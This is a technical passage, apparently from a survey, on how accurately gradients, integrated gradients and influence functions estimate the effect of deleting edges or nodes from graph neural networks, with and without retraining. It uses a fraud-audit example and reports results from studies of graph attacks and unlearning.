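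A ReLU hidden unit with a negative input contributes nothing to the gradient, even if a new edge would activate it. Suppose the unit's input is −0.2 and a new edge would add 0.5. The unit's output would rise from 0 to 0.3, but the gradient does not include this change.

The first-order estimate can even have the wrong sign when a hidden unit switches off. Suppose one unit enters the predicted class's margin with weight 1 and has an input of 0.2, while another enters with weight −1 and has an input of 1. An edit lowers the first input by 0.6 and the second by 0.4. The first-order estimate of the change in the margin is $-0.6 + 0.4 = -0.2$, which suggests that the edit weakens the prediction. But the first unit's output can fall by only 0.2 before it reaches zero, so the margin actually changes by $-0.2 + 0.4 = +0.2$ and the edit strengthens the prediction.

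Real networks also show such reversals. Zügner and colleagues plotted the gradient against the actual change in loss for several adjacency entries, and the signs disagreed in two of the plots. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) sampled edges attached to each node in Cora-ML to look for misleading gradients in a two-layer GCN. It reports several cases per node in which the gradient had the wrong sign or two edits together had the opposite effect to each one alone. The problem is therefore not rare, but the paper does not report what share of edges it affects.

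### Saturation and attention

The margin avoids a problem with the predicted probability, which barely responds to small changes in the scores when the softmax is saturated. With two classes, a margin of 8 corresponds to a probability of 0.9997, and the derivative of the probability with respect to the margin is only 0.0003. An edit that lowers the margin by 10 reduces the probability to 0.12 and flips the prediction, but the first-order estimate of the fall is 0.003. The cross-entropy loss for the predicted class has the same flat region.

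For a single target with two classes, saturation multiplies every edge's derivative by the same factor, so the ranking of edges does not change. But saturation can mislead an auditor who uses the estimates to predict a flip or to compare edges across targets. A confidently classified node would appear to have no critical edges, even if deleting one edge could reverse its margin.

Graph attention networks (GATs) add another source of error. They calculate a score for each neighbour from the features at both ends of the edge, and a softmax turns these scores into averaging weights. Let one edge have attention weight $\alpha$, and let the path to deletion shrink its share before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. If the neighbours' features and scores stay the same, then for one layer's average

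$$\text{exact change} = \frac{\text{first-order estimate}}{1-\alpha}.$$

With equal weights on ten neighbours, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the exact change is 1.11 times the estimate. If one of the ten has an attention weight of 0.9, the exact change from deleting its edge is ten times the estimate. A high degree therefore gives less protection against error than in a GCN. This formula leaves out the edit's effect on attention scores in later layers, where the features used to compute them also change.

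### Averaging the gradient along the path

Integrated gradients replace the derivative at the current graph with its average along the path from absent to present. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this average equals the exact change in the margin for a single edge with everything else fixed. In practice, one estimates the average by sampling the path. For the link to the obscure partner, averaging the derivative at weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gives −0.781, compared with an exact change of −0.783.

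Wu and colleagues ran an early test of this idea on graphs. They attacked 100 randomly chosen nodes in each of three networks, using the gradients of the predicted class scores with and without integration. Polblogs is a network of political blogs whose nodes have no features. The table gives the share of nodes still classified correctly after the attack.

| Gradient | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
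|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Integrated | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Integration was better on all three, but plain gradients still flipped at least 94 of the 100 nodes. In a second test on 40 nodes of Cora-ML, both methods flipped every node. The average probability margin was −0.83 after the plain attack and −0.90 after the integrated one. An attack needs only one set of edits that works, so it can succeed even if it ranks individual edges poorly. Wu and colleagues also retrained the models before scoring these attacks, so the results do not isolate the fixed-weight effect.

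They did keep the weights fixed when they compared importance scores. For one target node, they removed each edge and each node in turn and recorded the change in the predicted class's score. Most edges did not matter, but plain gradients assigned some importance to almost all of them and underestimated the importance of nodes. Integrated gradients with 20 steps looked much closer to the exact results. This is the most direct test of an audit in their study, but it only shows pictures of one node's neighbourhood and does not measure how closely the scores agree.

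Plain gradients did worse in experiments by Zügner and colleagues. They allowed each attack two more edits than the target node's degree, retrained a GCN, and measured the share of targets still classified correctly.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores from a linear model | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gradient of the loss | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Random links to other classes | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

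On Polblogs, following the gradient was no better than adding random links to nodes of other classes. The difference from the 0.04 in the first table may be partly because one study used the loss and the other used the class scores, but the studies also chose their targets differently.

With 20 steps, integrated gradients takes 20 gradient calculations to score one edge on its own, while recomputing the model's output exactly with that edge changed takes one run. Integration saves computation only if each step serves many edges at once, for example by scaling the whole adjacency matrix up from zero. The scores then divide the difference in output between the empty graph and the real one among all the edges, and an edge's share may not equal the effect of deleting it. Wu and colleagues describe their starting point for deletions as an all-zero matrix, but they write the formula for a single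 entry.

### How reliable is the ranking?

In *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce the computation needed for sampling by shortlisting pairs of nodes. Their method computes the plain gradient for every pair and discards those whose sign suggests that the edit would not help the attack. From the rest, it keeps the 64 pairs with the largest gradients and averages each pair's gradient at edge weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. For the link to the obscure partner, these five points give an estimate of −0.71, enough to predict the flip correctly.

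The method processes candidates in batches of 16, so it needs 20 gradient calculations in total. Recomputing all 64 edits exactly would take 64 forward passes. Since each gradient calculation needs both a forward and a backward pass, the saving is small. The shortlist also inherits the errors of the plain gradient. If an inactive hidden unit gives an important edge a derivative of zero, or of the wrong sign, the edge never reaches the sampling stage.

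An experiment tested the method by changing 5% of a graph's edges to lower overall accuracy, with retraining. Leaving out the shortlist and path sampling weakened the attack on GCNs by about one percentage point on each of four datasets. For example, accuracy on Cora after the attack was 74.6% without them and 73.7% with them. The sampling therefore seems to help, but this experiment measures the combined damage from many edits and gives little evidence about the accuracy of any one estimate.

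Liu and colleagues also examined how much the gradients depend on the training run. They trained the same model 500 times on the same graph from different random starting weights and recorded the gradients of two edges. The gradients averaged about 0.007 for one edge and about 0.004 for the other, but the distributions overlapped, so a single run could rank the edges in the wrong order. Averaging over successive rounds of the attack reduced this noise and improved the attack more than their other two corrections. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001 to the features of nearby nodes also made an edge's gradient fluctuate.

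An audit of one deployed model examines a single set of weights, so variation between training runs is not an estimation error, but it does limit what the auditor can conclude. A link that is critical in this model may be unimportant in another model trained on the same data, so the finding applies to the trained network and may not reveal anything about the account itself.

### Removing whole nodes

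*Fast Inference of Removal-Based Node Influence* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to nodes. It defines a node's influence as the total change in every other node's predicted class probabilities when the node and its edges are removed and the trained weights stay fixed. Its method, NORA, approximates this influence for all nodes with one forward and one backward pass.

NORA splits the change that removing a node causes at each layer into three parts. The removed node no longer contributes its hidden values to its neighbours, the neighbours' averaging weights change because their degrees fall, and the neighbours' own hidden values change and pass the effect on. NORA estimates the first part by multiplying the removed node's hidden values by the gradients of the summed predictions. It estimates the second from the degrees alone and handles the third by repeating the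 calculation through the earlier layers.

Several further simplifications let NORA use a single pass. It assumes that removing a node shifts the other predictions in a consistent direction, so their changes do not cancel when added. Parts of the derivation also assume that all nodes have the same degree, hidden values and gradients. Tuned constants set the balance between the gradient and degree terms.

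The table gives the Pearson correlation between the approximate and exact influences, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship. Ogbn-arxiv is a citation network of 169,343 computer science papers, and DrGAT is a variant of the GAT.

| Score | Cora, GCN | PubMed, GCN | ogbn-arxiv, GCN | ogbn-arxiv, DrGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORA | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.956 | 0.909 |
| Degree term only | 0.869 | 0.927 | 0.952 | 0.909 |
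| Gradient term only | 0.876 | 0.847 | 0.899 | 0.147 |

These correlations are high, but on the two larger datasets the degree term alone does almost as well as the full method. Much of the apparent accuracy therefore comes from the fact that well-connected nodes affect many others. For example, the most influential papers in ogbn-arxiv include the widely cited ones that introduced the Adam optimiser and the ResNet image classifier. With DrGAT, the gradient term alone is nearly useless. Li and colleagues name attention as one source of error, because their degree term imitates simpler ways of averaging.

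NORA also measures a node's total influence across predictions, which is broader than an audit of one prediction requires. A node can have little total influence and still determine the suspicious account's classification, as the obscure partner does. An auditor could adapt the gradient term to a single target by differentiating that target's margin instead of the summed predictions, but the published correlations would not apply to the result.

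*Graph Unlearning Meets Influence-aware Negative Preference Optimization* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) later used NORA for edges, in a method for making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain edges. The method scores each edge by adding the NORA scores of its two ends, and uses the sum to adjust how strongly nodes pass information along different edges. The sum may be adequate for setting those strengths, but it does not estimate the effect of deleting the edge. A redundant link between two hubs would receive a high score. In the fraud example, the link to the marketplace would probably rank above the link to the obscure partner, although only deleting the partner link flips the prediction.

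### When to estimate and when to recompute

Exact recomputation is often practical. Li and colleagues removed each of Cora's 2,708 nodes in turn and reran a GCN, which took 41 seconds in total, or about 15 milliseconds per run. On ogbn-arxiv, this took about 9 hours with a GCN and 41 hours with DrGAT, compared with less than a minute for NORA. NORA's time excludes computing the exact scores for 10% of the nodes, which they used to tune the method. Computing those scores took up most of the total time on large graphs.

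For a single target, the number of candidates depends mainly on whether the auditor considers insertions. Suppose every node in a graph of Cora's size has four links and there are no short loops. Then 52 existing edges and about 46,000 absent ones have an end within two steps of the target, and 2,703 of the absent edges would attach directly to it. At 15 milliseconds per run, testing all the deletions takes less than a second and testing all the insertions takes about 12 minutes. On ogbn-arxiv, testing just the insertions that attach directly to one target would take about 9 hours with a GCN, roughly as long as removing every node in turn.

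A search that leaves out insertions is faster, but it can miss the only edit that flips a prediction. Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *ATEX-CF*, give the example of a loan applicant, Alice, in a dataset where approval requires an income above 5 and more than three links. Alice has an income of 6 and three links, and the model predicts rejection. Adding one link can flip that prediction, but no deletion can. Their method considers deletions only in the target's neighbourhood and uses techniques from adversarial attacks to select a smaller set of possible insertions.

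Gradients are most useful for making this selection, but they can require a lot of memory. Akhondzadeh and colleagues point out that the gradient matrix has an entry for every pair of nodes, even when the graph has few edges. For ogbn-arxiv, that is about 29 billion entries, or 115 gigabytes at four bytes each. An audit of one target node can avoid most of this storage by keeping only the rows for nodes within two steps of the target.

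For a two-layer SGC, gradients are unnecessary even for insertions. Zügner and colleagues derived an exact update that takes advantage of how little of $S^2$ changes. For two different nodes $i$ and $j$,

$$[S^2]_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i\tilde d_j}}\left(\frac{A_{ij}}{\tilde d_i} + \frac{A_{ij}}{\tilde d_j} + \sum_k \frac{A_{ik}A_{kj}}{\tilde d_k}\right).$$

Editing the edge between $a$ and $b$ changes only the terms of the sum with $k=a$ or $k=b$, and any degrees and adjacency entries outside the sum that involve $a$ or $b$. One can therefore subtract the old terms and add the new ones, which takes a small, fixed number of operations per entry, regardless of graph size. Only the target's row matters, and most of its entries are zero.

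A nonlinear GCN has no such shortcut, because the ReLU must be recalculated for every affected node. The auditor can recompute the output exactly for every nearby deletion, rank the insertions by gradient, and recompute the output for those ranked highest. Doing the same for a random sample of the remaining insertions would roughly estimate how many flips the ranking missed.

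## Retraining effects in linear graph models

If the payment company deletes a disputed link and retrains its model, the deletion also has a retraining effect, which the classical influence function estimates. Among graph models, SGC best fits the assumptions behind this estimate.

Training an SGC fits a logistic regression to the labelled nodes' rows of the averaged features $Z = S^K X$. Let $z_k$ be the row for node $k$, $y_k$ its label and $\ell$ the cross-entropy loss. With $n$ labelled nodes and a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, training minimises

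$$J(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{k}\ell(z_k,y_k;\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2.$$

The penalty makes this function strictly convex in the weights, so its Hessian $H$ is invertible, as the influence formula requires. On Cora, each labelled node adds curvature to the loss in at most six directions, one fewer than the number of classes. Together, 140 labelled nodes add curvature in at most 840 of the 10,031 directions, and the curvature in the rest comes only from $\lambda$.

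The averaged features, however, are not linear in the edges, so *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* recomputes the affected rows of $Z$ exactly and uses a linear approximation only for the response of the weights.

### Replacing the affected training points

Let $z'_k$ be node $k$'s row after the deletion. It can differ from $z_k$ only if $k$ is within $K$ steps of at least one end of the edge. In a graph with four links per node and no short loops, 26 nodes are within two steps of a given edge. If 5.2% of nodes have labels, as on Cora, and the labels are scattered at random, an average of about 1.4 of those 26 nodes will be labelled. About a quarter of edges will have no labelled node within two steps, so deleting one of them has no retraining effect.

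For each affected labelled node, the edit amounts to removing the training point $(z_k, y_k)$ and adding $(z'_k, y_k)$. Give this replacement a weight $\varepsilon$:

$$J_\varepsilon(\theta) = J(\theta) + \varepsilon\sum_k\big[\ell(z'_k,y_k;\theta)-\ell(z_k,y_k;\theta)\big].$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ this is the original objective, and at $\varepsilon = 1/n$ it is exactly the objective on the edited graph. The implicit differentiation used earlier for a reweighted point gives the derivative of the minimiser at $\varepsilon = 0$. Multiplying by $1/n$ gives the first-order estimate

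$$\Delta\theta \approx -\frac1n H^{-1} g, \qquad g = \sum_k\big[\nabla\ell(z'_k,y_k;\hat\theta) - \nabla\ell(z_k,y_k;\hat\theta)\big].$$

(The published formula omits the $1/n$, which affects the size of the estimates but not their ranking.)

A regression with one weight can test the influence estimate against retraining. Suppose three labelled accounts have averaged features 2, 1 and −1 and labels 1, 1 and −1, and training minimises $\tfrac12\sum_k(\theta z_k-y_k)^2 + \theta^2$. The fitted weight is $4/8 = 0.5$. Deleting an edge lowers the first account's feature from 2 to 1. At the fitted weight, this changes the gradient of that account's loss, $z(\theta z - y)$, from 0 to −0.5. The Hessian of the total loss is 8, so the estimated change in the weight is $0.5/8 = 0.0625$, with no $1/n$ factor. Retraining gives a weight of $3/5 = 0.6$, a change of 0.1. The estimate has the right sign but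 is 37.5% too small.

The error comes entirely from the Hessian, which is still computed from the old data. With the smaller feature, the curvature is 5 instead of 8, and $0.5/5$ is exactly 0.1.

### Removing a node, and predicting a margin

Removing a node deletes all its edges, so the other labelled nodes nearby get new features as before. If the removed node $i$ has a label, its own loss term also disappears:

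$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac1n H^{-1}\Big(\mathbf 1\{i \text{ labelled}\}\,\nabla\ell(z_i,y_i;\hat\theta) - \sum_{k\neq i}\big[\nabla\ell(z'_k,y_k;\hat\theta)-\nabla\ell(z_k,y_k;\hat\theta)\big]\Big).$$

The labelled-node term should have a plus sign. *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* prints a minus, which would mean counting the label twice, but its own proof for replaced points implies a plus. So does the matching formula that Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023) give in *GIF*, a method for removing data from trained graph networks. Chien, Pan and Milenkovic (2022), in *Certified Graph Unlearning*, also add $\lambda\hat\theta$ to the node's gradient, because their objective gives each labelled node a share of the penalty that is removed with the node.

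These formulas estimate a change in the weights, and an audit needs a change in one node's margin. For SGC that step is simple because the margin is linear in the weights. Let $u$ be the weights of the predicted class minus those of its rival, and $\Delta u$ the corresponding part of $\Delta\theta$. After an edge edit, the margin of node $v$ is approximately

$$z'_v\cdot(u + \Delta u).$$

The product $z'_v\cdot u$ contains the fixed-weight effect exactly. Multiplying $\Delta u$ by the new features $z'_v$ rather than the old ones also captures the interaction between the edit and retraining, which a sum of two separate derivatives would miss. If an edge is too far from the target to change $z_v$, only the retraining effect remains, and a single linear system gives the estimates for all such edges. Edges near the target do change $z_v$, so each needs its own system, but there are few of them.

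### Why weak regularisation makes the estimates worse

Replacing the old Hessian with the one for the edited data, as in the example, gives one step of Newton's method. The step approximates the new loss by a quadratic around the old weights and moves to the quadratic's minimum. *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* uses the result as an intermediate point in bounding the error of the influence estimate.

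The general bound involves the smallest curvature that any single labelled node contributes in any direction. On Cora this is zero, since one node curves the loss in at most six of 10,031 directions. The bound then simplifies to

$$\text{error in the weights} \;\le\; \frac{C}{\lambda^3}\,\|g\|^2 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\|g\|.$$

The $\|g\|^2$ term bounds the distance from the Newton step to the retrained weights. Its constant $C$ measures how quickly the curvature changes as the weights move, and is zero for squared error. The term with $\|g\|/\lambda$ bounds the distance from the influence estimate to the Newton step. Both terms shrink when the edit changes the gradients less. Halving $\lambda$ doubles $\|g\|/\lambda$ and makes the $\|g\|^2$ term eight times as large.

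This bound shows what drives the error, but it is too loose to check an individual estimate. The curvature is at least $\lambda$ in every direction, so $\|g\|/\lambda$ is also an upper bound on the length of the estimated change (the error bound, like the published formula, omits the $1/n$). An error within the bound can therefore be as large as the estimate, so we cannot use the bound to confirm even the estimate's sign.

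Suppose a two-class SGC has 140 labels, and one labelled node's averaged features have length 1 and are orthogonal to those of every other labelled node. That node's label alone then determines the weights in the direction of its features. If we remove the label but leave the graph unchanged, the node's margin falls to zero.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | True fall in margin | Influence estimate | Share captured |
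|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.303 | 0.258 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 1.406 | 0.660 | 47% |
| 0.0001 | 3.095 | 0.781 | 25% |

A Newton step gives the true value in every row because, after the label is removed, only the quadratic penalty remains in that direction. The influence function uses a Hessian that still includes the label's curvature, so it underestimates how much the weight changes. The label's share of that curvature is larger when the penalty is weaker.

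On CiteSeer, which has 120 training labels, the rank correlation between estimated and actual edge influences also fell as the penalty weakened. The 10% of edges whose endpoints had the most links in total had smaller influences and more accurate estimates, probably because deleting one link among many changes the averaged features only slightly. An auditor has little control over the accuracy of the estimates, because the deployed model already has its own $\lambda$, and strengthening the penalty would improve the estimates only by changing the model being audited.

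### When the Newton step is more accurate

For removing one label from a two-class SGC, the difference between the methods has a simple form. If the model gives the node a probability $p$ of being in class 1, then

$$\text{Newton step} = \frac{\text{influence estimate}}{1-h}, \qquad h = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,z^\top H^{-1} z.$$

This is the Sherman–Morrison identity again. Here $h$, which statisticians call leverage, is the share of the curvature along the node's own features that the node itself contributes. It plays the same role as effective resistance did for edges in label propagation. If every labelled node had the same leverage, the influence function would underestimate the effect of every removal by the same factor, and the ranking would not change. In practice, unusual nodes have higher leverage, so the influence function underestimates their effects the most. An edge edit removes some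 curvature and adds new curvature in its place, so the influence function can overestimate or underestimate its effect.

In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) worked out how the errors grow in convex problems. Their main test case is removing $k$ of the $n$ data points from a logistic regression with $d$ independent, normally distributed features. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

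| Points removed | Error of the Newton step | Gap between Newton step and influence function |
|---|---|---|
| Random set | $kd/n^2$ | $(k^{3/2}d^{1/2} + k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ |
| Worst set | $(k^2+kd)/n^2$ | $(k^2 + k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ |

For one random point, the Newton step's error scales as $d/n^2$, and the gap between the Newton step and the influence function scales as $d^{3/2}/n^2$. The influence function is therefore worse by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, which is ten with 100 features. Both errors are small when there are many more points than features. The Newton step has a clear advantage when $d$ is much larger than $k$, as is usual when an auditor tests a single change. When the worst set is much larger than the number of features, the two errors grow at the same rate.

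These rates require $n$ to be much larger than both $d^2$ and $k^2$, so they do not apply to Cora, which has 140 labels and 1,433 features per class. The reason for the Newton step's advantage still applies, and should apply more strongly, because with few labels and many features each label can supply much of the curvature in its own direction.

Earlier theory did not explain this advantage. It assumed strong curvature everywhere, which logistic regression has only because of the penalty, and produced error bounds that scale as $k^2d/(n^2\lambda^3)$. The best $\lambda$ for prediction typically shrinks like $d/n$, which turns the bound into $k^2n/d^2$. This grows with more data even though the actual error falls.

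Rubinstein and Hopkins replace the global assumption with two local ones. The loss on the remaining data must have curvature of at least some $c$ within a radius $r$ of the point where the Newton step lands, and the gradient left at that point by the change in curvature along the step must be at most $b$. If $b/c < r$, a minimum lies within $b/c$ of the landing point, because moving a distance $s$ away adds at least $cs$ to the outward slope. Once $s$ exceeds $b/c$, this outweighs the leftover gradient, and the loss can only rise from there. For a convex loss such as SGC's, that minimum is the retrained model. An auditor can in principle check both conditions without retraining.

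The Newton step needs a new inverse Hessian for every change, while the influence function reuses one. For edge edits on a sparsely labelled graph, a small correction to the old inverse is enough, because each affected labelled node changes Cora's Hessian in at most 12 directions, six for its old features and six for its new ones.

For removing $k$ of $n$ training points, Rubinstein and Hopkins analyse a compromise that adds up the separate Newton steps for each point. They prove that this sum is almost as accurate as a joint Newton step for the worst sets. For large random sets, the sum must also be multiplied by $n/(n-k)$. With that correction, it came close to the joint step on film reviews classified by logistic regression.

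### Tests against retraining

*Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* compared its estimates with actual retraining on Cora, PubMed and CiteSeer. The researchers removed one labelled node's loss term, one edge or one whole training node at a time, retrained the SGC, and recorded the change in total loss on the 500 validation nodes. Spearman rank correlations between the estimated and actual changes ranged from 0.847 to 0.981. The correlations were also high on three larger graphs with 119,000 to 246,000 edges each. Retraining for every edge in these graphs would have taken too long, so the researchers sampled 10,000 edges from each.

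The influences roughly followed a power law, with a small proportion of edges having a relatively large effect. This helps an audit, because a short list could contain most of the edges worth checking. But Spearman's correlation weights every position in the ranking equally, including those of the many edges that hardly matter, so a ranking could score 0.95 and still have mistakes among the top ten.

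The estimates were accurate enough to help choose many edges to delete. Deleting edges estimated to raise the validation loss, with the number chosen by validation accuracy, improved SGC's test accuracy from 81.0% to 82.0% on Cora and from 71.9% to 73.7% on CiteSeer. But the method assumes that the effects of several deletions add up, and Song, Kim and Yang (2023), in *RGE*, found strong interactions between edges attached to the same training node. Deleting several of these edges together could hurt the model even when each edge looked harmful on its own.

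The attack experiments used SGC as a stand-in for a nonlinear GCN. They deleted the edges whose removal was estimated to raise the SGC's validation loss most, then trained a GCN on the remaining graph. The table compares this GCN's accuracy with the accuracy after MetaAttack, an established method that differentiates through training and was restricted here to deleting edges. MetaAttack ran out of memory on PubMed.

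| Edges deleted | Cora, influence | Cora, MetaAttack | CiteSeer, influence | CiteSeer, MetaAttack | PubMed, influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 81.1% | 70.1% | 70.1% | 79.8% |
| 1% | 77.3% | 79.6% | 69.3% | 70.4% | 69.3% |
| 3% | 74.2% | 77.1% | 67.4% | 69.3% | 65.2% |
| 5% | 72.8% | 73.3% | 64.7% | 65.4% | 64.1% |

So the edges identified by the SGC estimates also matter to a GCN, at least in aggregate. On Cora, the advantage over MetaAttack is 2.3 percentage points at 1% but only half a point at 5%, or about five of the 1,000 test nodes.

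Removing labelled nodes lowered accuracy far more per change than deleting edges did. Removing the 14 of Cora's 140 training nodes (10%) with the largest estimated influence reduced the GCN's accuracy to 59.8%. Removing 14 at random left it at 80.3%, and removing the 14 with the most links left it at 78.7%. Deleting 5% of Cora's edges, by comparison, removes about 271.

All of these results concern average loss or accuracy, not whether the method finds the edge that flips one chosen prediction. A method could estimate changes in the average well and still miss that edge. Suppose deleting an edge lowers the probability of the correct class for one validation node from 0.55 to 0.45. With two classes the prediction flips, but the node's loss rises by only 0.2, which adds 0.0004 to the average over 500 nodes. An edge that slightly worsens a few hundred predictions without flipping any could easily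 rank higher. Accuracy can also stay the same when predictions flip, because those that become correct cancel those that become wrong. Ranking edges by their estimated effect on a single node's margin requires only a different gradient, but the published correlations are little evidence of how accurate that ranking would be.

### Removing data from trained models

Much of the work on these formulas has a different purpose, machine unlearning. A person may have a legal right to have their data deleted, but a trained model can retain traces of it. Retraining from scratch after every request takes a lot of computation, so researchers estimate the weights that retraining would give and use those estimates as the model's new weights.

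Chien and colleagues approximate retraining for SGC with a Newton step on the edited graph. For least-squares regression, the result matches retraining exactly. For logistic regression, a small gradient remains, so they add random noise during training to hide what it might reveal about the deleted data. The amount of noise depends on a proven bound on this gradient. For deleting an edge, the bound is proportional to $K^2/(\lambda^4 m)$ when $\lambda$ is small, where $m$ is the number of labelled nodes. For deleting a node, it also grows with the square of the node's degree. In their experiments, deleting higher-degree nodes did leave larger gradients.

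These worst-case bounds are very loose. With 140 labels, two rounds of averaging and $\lambda = 0.01$, the edge bound is about 770,000, while the gradient on the edited graph before any update is at most 280, since each labelled node contributes at most 2. Chien and colleagues therefore also use a tighter bound, calculated from the actual data and step, and retrain only once its running total exceeds a preset budget. When they deleted 20% of Cora's nodes, this method was four times as fast as retraining after each request and lost 0.1% in test accuracy.

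The tighter bound could also help an auditor. In the two-class setup, the size of the leftover gradient divided by $m\lambda$ bounds the error in the weights. It also bounds the error in any node's score, because the averaged features have length at most 1. If a node's estimated score is further from zero than this bound, retraining after this particular edit must give the node the same class as the estimate.

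Wu and colleagues designed GIF for the same purpose, but to work with any graph neural network. They add the neighbours whose features change to the ordinary influence formula, which gives the same estimate as the replacement argument above. They tested it with SGC on CS, a network of 18,333 researchers linked by co-authorship. They deleted 5% of the edges and compared the updated model with a retrained one by F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

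| Dataset | F1, retrained | F1, GIF | Time, retrained | Time, GIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.8236 | 0.8129 | 6.63 s | 0.12 s |
| CiteSeer | 0.7132 | 0.6892 | 7.16 s | 0.12 s |
| CS | 0.9165 | 0.9164 | 58.12 s | 0.24 s |

GIF is fast partly because it never forms $H$. To find $H^{-1}v$ for a vector $v$, it starts with $x = v$ and repeatedly replaces $x$ with $v + x - Hx$, first rescaling $H$ if needed for convergence. Convergence is slow where the loss is nearly flat. In a direction with curvature 0.01, GIF's 100 rounds would recover only 64% of the answer. A weak penalty therefore causes a second underestimate in addition to the one from the outdated Hessian, though a better linear solver would remove the second.

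In another experiment, Wu and colleagues added links between nodes of different classes in Cora, trained on the corrupted graph, and then used each method to remove the links. On SGC, GIF's F1 scores were about 1% to 5% higher than the ordinary influence formula's, so the affected neighbours matter.

The updated and retrained models can have similar F1 scores and still disagree on a chosen node's margin. The accuracy figures for the attacks have the same limitation. Agreement is harder to achieve in nonlinear networks, for which GIF was also intended, and later tests found its estimates much less reliable there.

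## Retraining effects in nonlinear graph neural networks

Adding a ReLU between the layers turns an SGC into a GCN, whose loss is not convex in the weights. Training can then end at one of many minima or stop before reaching one, and the random starting weights can affect a prediction more than the edit does.

### Singular and indefinite Hessians

The smallest two-layer network has one weight per layer, $a$ and $b$, and outputs their product. Suppose training minimises $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. Every pair with $ab=1$ is a minimum, including (1, 1) and (2, 0.5). The Hessians at the minimum (1, 1) and at (0.5, 0.5), where training might stop early, are

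$$H(1,1)=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad H(0.5,0.5)=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&-0.5\\-0.5&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix at (1, 1) is singular, because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same small amount barely changes the product. It has no inverse, so the influence formula is undefined there.

The matrix at (0.5, 0.5) is invertible but indefinite, so the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. In the direction that raises both weights equally, the curvature is −0.25. The influence formula divides a push in this direction by that curvature, so a small upward push gives an estimate that both weights will fall by four times the size of the push.

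### Starting weights and the meaning of retraining

When several sets of weights fit the labels equally well, the result of retraining depends on the initial weights. Suppose a model has two weights and no penalty, and scores each node by a weighted sum of its averaged features. Its one labelled node has averaged features (1, 1) and a target score of 1. The audited node has averaged features (1, 0), so its score is the first weight.

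Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the label. With squared error, gradient descent converges to the pair nearest its starting point, so starting at (0, 0) gives weights of (0.5, 0.5) and a score of 0.5 for the audited node. Suppose an edge edit changes the labelled node's features to (1, 0.8).

| Training data | Starting weights | Score of audited node |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 0) | 0.500 |
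| Edited | (0.5, 0.5), the trained weights | 0.561 |
| Edited | (0, 0) | 0.610 |
| Original | (0.6, −0.6) | 1.100 |
| Edited | (0.6, −0.6) | 1.137 |

The edit's effect on the score depends on the starting point. It is 0.110 when both runs start at (0, 0) and 0.037 when both start at (0.6, −0.6). Changing the starting point without making the edit moves the score by 0.6, more than five times the larger effect.

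The training labels also underdetermine the weights of a two-layer GCN on Cora. With 16 hidden units, the network has $1{,}433\times16 + 16\times7 = 23{,}040$ weights, excluding biases. The 140 labelled nodes constrain small changes in those weights in at most 840 directions, the same limit as for SGC. The initial weights, any penalty and the stopping time determine the solution in the remaining directions.

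### Early tests on image classifiers

In 2017 Koh and Liang reported good estimates for a small convolutional network, which encouraged others to use influence functions in deep learning. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested how far that success extended.

The first experiment used a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian, trained on Iris, a collection of flower measurements. With a penalty on large weights, the Spearman correlation between estimated and actual influences was 0.97. Without the penalty, the Hessian was singular. Adding 0.001 to its diagonal made it invertible, but the correlation fell to 0.508. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units per layer lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Deeper networks had sharper curvature and less accurate estimates.

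They then tested larger image classifiers. For the test image with the highest loss, they found the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence and retrained the network with each one removed in turn. The table gives Spearman correlations for networks trained with the penalty.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
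| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The penalty did not always help. It lowered the correlation for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 from 0.69 to 0.42. Accuracy also varied with the prediction being explained. For a small convolutional network on a tenth of MNIST, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. An auditor of one account therefore could not rely on a good average correlation for the whole network.

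On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15, but the actual influences were also unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more epochs without removing anything, the loss on one test image changed by 0.679. Anyone comparing estimates with retraining could easily mistake such a change for the effect of deleting an image. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues considered the cause of the fragility still unclear and re-examined the metrics and procedures behind these tests.

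### What damped influence functions approximate

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining into five parts.

| Source of disagreement | What differs |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining begins from random weights instead of the trained ones |
| Proximity gap | The estimate includes damping, which keeps the weights near their old values |
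| Non-convergence gap | Retraining continues an unfinished optimisation |
| Linearisation error | The estimate uses a first-order approximation |
| Solver error | The software only approximately solves the linear system |

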